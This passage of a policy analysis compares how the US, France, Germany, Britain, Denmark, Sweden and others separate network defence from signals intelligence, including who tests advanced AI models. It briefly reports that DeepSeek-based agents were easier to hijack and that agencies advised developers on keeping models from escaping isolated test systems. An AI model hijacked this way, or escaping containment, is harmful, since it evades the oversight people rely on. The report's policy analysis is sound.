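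CAISI used to do some of that publishing. In 2025, it reported that AI agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than agents built on American models. CAISI doesn't serve spies, so outsiders have less reason to suspect a hidden motive in its results. It also gains nothing by declaring a model dangerous, whereas the NSA can gain early access to models it labels dangerous.

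The government has weakened this alternative. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays the account of several people familiar with the matter, who said officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny office with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research and was reporting to the White House. The November article supports the claim that publishing stopped, but it doesn't prove that anyone ordered it.

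CAISI's troubles suggest that a civilian tester would not automatically be independent. The White House can silence a small office in the Commerce Department more easily than it can an agency the size of the NSA. The NSA is more skilled partly because it has more money. The government could fund a capable civilian tester or lend it NSA staff, but building up the codebreaking knowledge that mattered in December would take years.

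The developers' own tests can't fill the gap, because a company that checks its own model has a commercial reason to find it safe enough to sell. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The government could divide the work instead. The NSA would keep running the secret tests, but CAISI would receive every result and publish the scores after a model's release. The director would need CAISI's agreement before labelling a model. Any software flaw found during a test would go to the software's maker within days unless officials outside the NSA agreed to withhold it. The NSA would lose some freedom to exploit what it learns from other companies' products, and CAISI would need a leader, more staff with security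 clearances and permission to publish.

A White House task force could propose something like this. Its charter, adopted in October, gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, so he would have to recommend taking power away from an agency he oversees.

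## How countries divide the two functions, and with what results

A CAISI veto over the NSA's labels would move one decision out of the agency but otherwise leave its dual mandate unchanged. Other governments have separated the two missions much more fully, and some have recently recombined them.

Countries differ in what they separate. A government can put the defenders in their own agency, so that their chief doesn't report to a spy chief. It can put that agency under a different minister, so that only a prime minister or president has authority over both. A separate budget stops a director from quietly moving money from defence to collection, and a separate staff means that defenders don't depend on the spies for promotion. Separate data keeps a victim's logs away from the people who choose surveillance targets. Finally, a government can keep all of these together but give defenders the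 final decision on whether to disclose a flaw.

A country can separate the two functions in some of these ways but not others. France has separated everything except the decision about flaws that its spies keep secret, because no public rule gives its defenders a say in it. British defenders share an agency, a minister and a budget with the spies, but the defenders' chief normally decides what happens to such flaws.

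| Country and defender | Separate from signals intelligence | Who appoints the defender's head | Whether defenders learn of withheld flaws | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, ANSSI | Agency, ministry, budget, staff, data | The government | No public rule | The prime minister or president settles disputes |
| Germany, BSI | Agency, ministry, budget, staff, data | The federal government | Yes, unless secrecy rules prevent it | The interior minister can instruct the BSI |
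| United States, CISA | Agency, ministry, budget, staff, data | The president, with the Senate's consent | Through Homeland Security's seat on the review board | The board votes, and a loser can appeal to the White House |
| Britain, NCSC | The decision, and staff in part | GCHQ | Yes, through the equities review | The NCSC's chief normally decides |
| Canada, Cyber Centre | Staff in part | The signals agency | Yes, through an internal review | The signals agency's chief |
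| Australia, ACSC | Staff in part | The signals agency | Yes, through an internal review | The signals agency's director-general |
| New Zealand, NCSC | Staff in part | The signals agency | No public rule | The signals agency's director-general |
| Denmark, civil security agency | Agency, ministry, budget and staff, but military intelligence kept network monitoring | The civil ministry | No public rule | Ministers settle disputes |
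| Sweden, NCSC | Staff in part | The signals agency, whose own head the government appoints | No public rule | The signals agency's director-general |

A government with no public rule may have a secret one, but companies and hospitals can't rely on a rule they don't know about.

### Separate agencies in France and Germany

ANSSI, the French agency that secures networks, opened in 2009. It belongs to an office that coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister, while the main foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, answers to the armed forces minister. In 2018 a French government review of cyber defence defended this division, partly because companies accept a state's help more readily when the helpers don't spy. ANSSI's parent office produced the review, so it was endorsing an arrangement it had designed.

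Separating the two functions makes one kind of reporting safer. Since 2023 French law has required software makers to report significant flaws in their products to ANSSI, an agency with no surveillance mission of its own. In China such reports reach an office of the intelligence ministry.

French spies have no matching public duty. If the DGSE found the header flaw in the mail server from the first section, no published rule would require it to tell ANSSI. The two agencies and other services meet in a centre that coordinates the response to serious attacks, but the DGSE could attend every meeting without mentioning the flaw.

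Germany separated information security from its foreign intelligence service, the BND, roughly as the President's Review Group later proposed for the NSA. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the BND's cipher office and opened in January 1991. It went to the interior ministry, while the BND stayed under the Chancellery.

German law has long required federal bodies to tell the BSI about flaws that matter to other authorities' systems. But the law exempts information protected by secrecy rules or by agreements with third parties, which probably covers most of what the BND would want to keep. In June 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state has a duty to help protect people's computers, and that the authorities must weigh the danger to everyone else before police leave an unknown flaw open for surveillance. Later that year, a new coalition promised that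 the state would not buy flaws or keep them open, and that a more independent BSI would manage them. The coalition broke up in November 2024 without passing a law to do this.

After more than three decades with a separate defensive agency, Germany still had no public procedure like the American or British one for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. This supports the warning that moving the defenders into their own agency does not by itself give them a say in what happens to the flaws the spies find. The separation may also have reduced the pressure for such a procedure, since no German agency had to defend a dual mandate in public.

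### Defenders inside the signals agency

Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre inside its signals agency, GCHQ, in 2016. Canada opened a Cyber Centre inside its own signals agency, the Communications Security Establishment, in October 2018 and moved cyber staff there from two civilian departments. Australia made its cyber centre part of the Australian Signals Directorate the same year. In 2023 New Zealand transferred its civilian computer emergency response team from the business ministry to its signals agency, the GCSB.

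These four countries and the United States share signals intelligence closely through the Five Eyes alliance. This may partly explain why the four chose similar designs, because a defender inside the signals agency can read allies' reports under existing agreements. The four could also copy one another, so their choices are weaker evidence for the design than four independent ones would be.

Outside checks on these agencies differ more between countries than the agencies' structures do. In Canada, an Intelligence Commissioner, who must be a current or retired senior judge, has to approve certain ministerial authorisations, including some for defending networks, before the agency can act on them. British inspectors can only recommend changes to GCHQ. Canada and Australia have published outlines of how they decide whether to disclose a security flaw. In both countries, the signals agency makes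 the decision internally, and under Australia's 2019 principles disclosure is the normal outcome.

Australia also passed a law in 2024 limiting what officials may do with information that companies volunteer about an attack. It was meant mainly to reassure companies that regulators would not use the reports against them, and it does not stop intelligence agencies from using the reports in their own work. The law is therefore more useful to companies worried about fines than to those worried about surveillance of their foreign customers.

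According to the economic argument for separation, a spy agency will reward collection more than defence. Australia is a small counterexample, because Abigail Bradshaw, who had run its cyber centre, became head of the whole signals agency in September 2024. Success in defence can evidently lead to the top job. Ambitious staff on the defensive side would notice her promotion, but it doesn't show how the agency rewards several thousand other people.

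### CISA beside the NSA

The United States divides network defense between the NSA, its signals intelligence agency, and CISA, which Congress created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security. In the mail server case, the submarine company could get help from the NSA, but the hospitals and town councils would need to go to CISA.

CISA can order civilian departments to fix a flaw, and the NSA's director can do the same for national security systems, but neither can give orders to the other. Through its parent department, which has one vote on the American review board, CISA can learn of flaws that other agencies want to keep secret.

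This separate defender has lost about a third of its staff, nearly 1,000 people, since the start of 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traces the cuts to President Trump's anger at Chris Krebs, the agency's first director, who had called the 2020 election secure. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom to contact at the agency to share threat information. The agency had also not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

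The administration's budget proposal for the next fiscal year would cut up to $707 million and 766 full-time jobs from CISA, but in March the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people. By September CISA was preparing to hire about 250, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). That would replace roughly a quarter of those who left, and the new recruits won't have their predecessors' contacts at water companies and banks.

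CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. The nominee, Michael LoSapio, is the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. He told senators on 19 November that he would look for gaps left by cuts at the agency and report back, but he would not say that it needed more money (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also denied that anyone had attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. One senator from each party then planned to hold up the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

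The two agencies differed most visibly in their access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April the NSA was using the model and CISA was not, though Anthropic had briefed CISA on what it could do, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 11 June, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials had considered having CISA scan federal networks with the model. CISA got full access at about that time but had no clear guidance from the White House, according to a report the following week, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By July CISA was reportedly using the model to look for bugs in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

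The NSA therefore had a head start of at least seven weeks with a tool that could find flaws in the software CISA's clients use. Any flaw that the NSA alone found in that time would have reached CISA only if the NSA chose to pass it on or the review board considered it. Nobody has publicly explained the delay. It might have come from CISA's lack of staff, Anthropic's choice of partners, or the administration's quarrel with the company, although the NSA got the tool despite that quarrel.

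Supporters of a single agency could argue that presidents depend on the NSA's intelligence and so have a reason to protect everyone who works there, including the defenders. CISA produces no daily intelligence for the president. Its decline is good evidence that a separate defender can be politically weak, but the decline came from one unusual quarrel over an election. It is also easy to see because CISA's budget and headcount are public, whereas outsiders might never find out if an NSA director moved a third of the agency's defenders to collection.

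The two defenders still work together. In October 2026 they led a group of federal agencies in advising AI developers on how to keep models from escaping the isolated systems used to test them (Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

### Denmark moves half of its cyber centre out

Denmark and Sweden are similar countries facing much the same Russian threat, and in 2024 they reorganised in opposite directions.

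Denmark put its Centre for Cyber Security (CFCS) inside the Defence Intelligence Service, its military and foreign intelligence agency, in December 2012. The Danish defence ministry's review, *Analyse af forankringen af CFCS' virksomhedsrettede indsats* (2023), gives three reasons: the centre could base its warnings on intelligence, the spy service already employed specialists, and the state would not have to build the same capability twice. British and American officials defend a single agency in much the same way.

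Critics objected to the arrangement for years. Institut for Menneskerettigheder (2019), the national human rights institute, warned that only a defence ministry guideline separated the centre's data from the intelligence side. It also questioned a plan to keep data unrelated to any attack for three years instead of 13 months. The ministry's later review describes a firmer barrier, with legislation that let the centre share network monitoring data with the rest of the service only in very special cases. Even if the ministry was right, a company deciding whether to join had to trust a secret service to judge which cases qualified.

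For that review, the ministry consulted ten business groups and companies. Several respondents reported that firms hesitated to connect to the centre's sensors, which monitor a member's network traffic for signs of attack. The firms didn't know what the centre would do with the data, and some thought they would get little in return. Telecoms companies also hesitated because the centre regulated them and could punish them for what it saw.

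But most respondents wanted the centre's advice to draw on secret intelligence. One thought the problem was the centre's attitude to business, not its place in government. So the review supports the claim that a link to spies makes some firms share less, but it doesn't show how many firms stayed away for that reason or that moving the centre would bring them in. Staff at the ministry that ran the spy service wrote the review, which makes the criticism they passed on more credible.

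On 29 August 2024 a royal resolution gave much of the centre's work to a new Ministry for Societal Security and Preparedness, which also took over crisis work from eight other ministries. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen said that Denmark had to prepare for more cyberattacks (Wass (2024)), and the government's stated reasons had little to do with conflicts of interest.

The move was also only partial. According to *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 3* (Schack Pedersen, 2025), an answer to parliament from the new ministry's head, a new civil agency took over advice, security standards, telecoms security and NIS 2, the EU's main cybersecurity law. Military intelligence kept the sensors, the response to attacks in progress and the work for the armed forces. It therefore still receives companies' network traffic, which firms had been reluctant to share.

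Behrndtz and Back (2025), in *Samfundssikkerhed under opbrud*, interviewed staff before, during and after the move. At a breakfast meeting in December 2024, managers told those who were leaving to hand in their access keys at once, in front of their colleagues. Their new keys opened far fewer doors. One employee said it was impossible to do the job properly without intelligence. Another expected future reports to be "copy/paste" from a large private security company. A third said the intelligence service was often bad at sharing, and that the departing staff would now find this out for themselves.

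The same interviews also contain evidence for separation. An employee recalled a company that didn't want the centre to look at its traffic "because we are an intelligence service". Another looked forward to working with people who considered preparedness most important. Behrndtz and Back also worry that the defenders who stayed behind may be drawn further into the spy service's closed culture and become harder for companies to work with.

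These accounts describe what staff feared and felt during a reorganisation, and those who had just lost status and access had reason to expect the worst. Nobody has yet published a comparison of Danish warnings, or of companies' willingness to share information, before and after the move. The intelligence oversight board, TET, inspected the cyber centre intensively in 2024, but its task is to check whether the services obey the law, not whether the new structure improves protection.

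The civil ministry is meanwhile rebuilding the monitoring capacity it lost. Ministeriet for Samfundssikkerhed og Beredskab's *Nyt fælles 24/7-situationscenter og særlig indsats på cyberområdet i lyset af hybridkrig* announced a cyber operations centre, a broad monitoring network and a new crisis centre, at a cost of about a billion kroner over four years. The ministry expects the network to be fully working from 2029. Since military intelligence kept its own sensors, Denmark may end up with two networks, the duplication it wanted to avoid in 2012. Companies could then choose the civil network, and their choices would be better evidence of whom they trust than a survey.

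### Sweden moves its centre in

When Sweden's national cyber centre began in 2020, four agencies shared responsibility for it: the signals agency FRA, the armed forces, the security police and the civil contingencies agency. In April 2024 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and five other ministers wrote in a newspaper that the arrangement had led to weak management and unclear responsibility, and that FRA would take charge (Nordic Defence Sector). The decision took effect that autumn, and the government set aside 50 million kronor in its 2025 budget to help FRA develop the centre.

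The government seems to have decided early. The defence ministry sent the proposal out for comment on 26 April, one day before the ministers' article, according to FRA's formal reply, *Promemorian Ett nytt Nationellt cybersäkerhetscenter* (2024). TechSverige, a technology industry association, complained in *Government information security policy meets reality* (2024) that the proposal had gone to only 11 agencies and no businesses, whereas more than 210 organisations had commented on the report about applying NIS 2. Leaving out businesses matters because their willingness to share data is central to the case against housing defenders with spies.

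An official inquiry then recommended that FRA also take over CERT-SE, the national team that responds to cyberattacks (The Record). In 2026 the civil agency transferred that team to FRA along with its other cybersecurity work. FRA says that support for municipalities and businesses will continue as before (Nordic Defence Sector). The government has also made the centre a contact point for companies that develop advanced AI models. A developer that finds a worrying hacking ability in a model would therefore report it to an agency that could use the same ability to spy, much as American developers do with the NSA.

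Sweden's reform solves a problem with having four agencies share a centre: each can wait for another to act, and a hospital under attack may not know whom to call. But the government could have fixed this by putting any of the four in charge, including the civil agency. It chose the agency with the strongest technical skills and the most to gain from unpatched flaws, and it published no equities review with its decision.

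There is no independent evaluation of the Swedish reform either. The government has asked FRA, through the centre, to develop a model for measuring how well the country's cybersecurity is improving by 2029 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden Assigns FRA to 'Measure Cybersecurity'*). FRA is a sensible source of data because it knows a great deal about attacks on Sweden. But it is now responsible for much of the work the model will measure, and it has little reason to include figures such as the number of companies that stopped sending it logs.

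### When the conflict moves up to the ministry

Separate agencies still need somebody to settle their disputes, and that person may oversee surveillance too. Germany's interior minister is responsible for the BSI, the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. In 2017 the ministry also opened ZITiS, an office that develops tools to help police and intelligence services access encrypted data. The BND, which the BSI left in 1991, is outside that ministry, so the split removed the BSI's conflict with the BND but left it exposed to one with the police and domestic intelligence.

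In 2015 the German news site Netzpolitik published internal documents showing that the BSI had helped the federal police develop software for secretly searching suspects' computers, while publicly denying its involvement. A company that had trusted the BSI because it was organisationally separate from the spy agencies would have been wrong to assume that it did no surveillance work.

The interior minister can also remove the BSI's president. In October 2022 Nancy Faeser, then the minister, barred Arne Schönbohm from running the office after a television programme alleged that he had been too close to an association with Russian links. The reason had nothing to do with withheld security flaws, but a later president who wanted to refuse help with a hacking tool would know how quickly a minister can act. German law requires the BSI to base its work for ministries on scientific and technical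 findings. Its staff can cite this in a dispute, but the ministry can still give them instructions.

The US Secretary of Homeland Security oversees both CISA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In August 2025 ICE revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, a company whose spyware has broken into phones through flaws that the makers of apps and phones didn't know about. Three months later CISA warned users of messaging apps about commercial spyware. If CISA had learned of a flaw that Paragon was using, the secretary would have had to choose between CISA's interest in getting it fixed and ICE's interest in leaving it open.

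The department can also move the defenders' staff to other work. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) describes reports that the department reassigned some CISA employees to ICE, Customs and Border Protection, and other immigration offices at the end of 2025. Critics of combined agencies fear a similar shift away from defence, but towards intelligence and within a single agency.

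France separates the two functions by ministry, but not at the top. ANSSI works for the prime minister, who also authorises the intelligence services' surveillance inside France. Denmark now has the clearest separation, because two ministers would have to disagree openly before the prime minister settled a dispute. Sweden has the least separation, because the defence ministry was already responsible for both FRA and the civil contingencies agency before the move.

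Moving a dispute up to ministers still changes how it is decided. A prime minister has many other concerns, knows less about mail servers than an agency chief, and will hear about only the minority of flaws that someone thinks important enough to raise. But two ministers who disagree will usually leave letters and minutes that an inspector or a later inquiry can read, whereas an agency chief can settle an internal argument without a written record.

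### What anyone can compare

Counts of disclosed flaws would be the most direct measure of how each design treats defence. The United States has published only one annual count, and none of the other eight countries in the table appears to publish any. Even full counts would be hard to compare. If one country disclosed 40 flaws and another 20, the first might be more willing to disclose them, or it might employ twice as many people to find them.

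The evidence on trust comes mostly from Denmark and consists of what firms and their associations said about an agency inside a spy service. A better measure is what firms do, such as joining a voluntary monitoring network or reporting an attack early. But NIS 2 now requires many European companies to report serious incidents whether or not they trust the recipient. Denmark began applying it in July 2025 and Sweden in January 2026, so a rise in reports in either country could be due to the new requirement rather than the reorganisation.

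Staffing figures don't consistently favour either design. ANSSI has grown from little more than a hundred people to over 600 since it opened, and the BSI employs more than 1,500. CISA was larger than the two combined before it lost a third of its staff. A separate defensive agency can therefore grow or shrink depending on who governs. Defensive staff inside signals agencies are harder to count because most of those agencies don't publish how they divide their staff.

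Nobody publishes how long a warning takes to get from the first official who learns of an attack to the person who can stop it, which is the figure that would matter most to the hospitals. Supporters of a single agency expect Denmark's warnings to slow down now that its civil advisers have lost their access to intelligence, and they may be right. Checking this would require knowing when military intelligence noticed each attack, which is secret.

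Denmark and Sweden aren't a clean experiment either, because Denmark moved only part of its centre, both reforms are about two years old, and AI changed the speed of attacks in both countries while staff were still changing offices. When five House Democrats asked Congress's audit office in August 2026 to study the American cuts, they wrote that "little is known" about the effect on CISA's services (Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026)). Those cuts were larger and more sudden than either reform, so their effects should be easier to detect.
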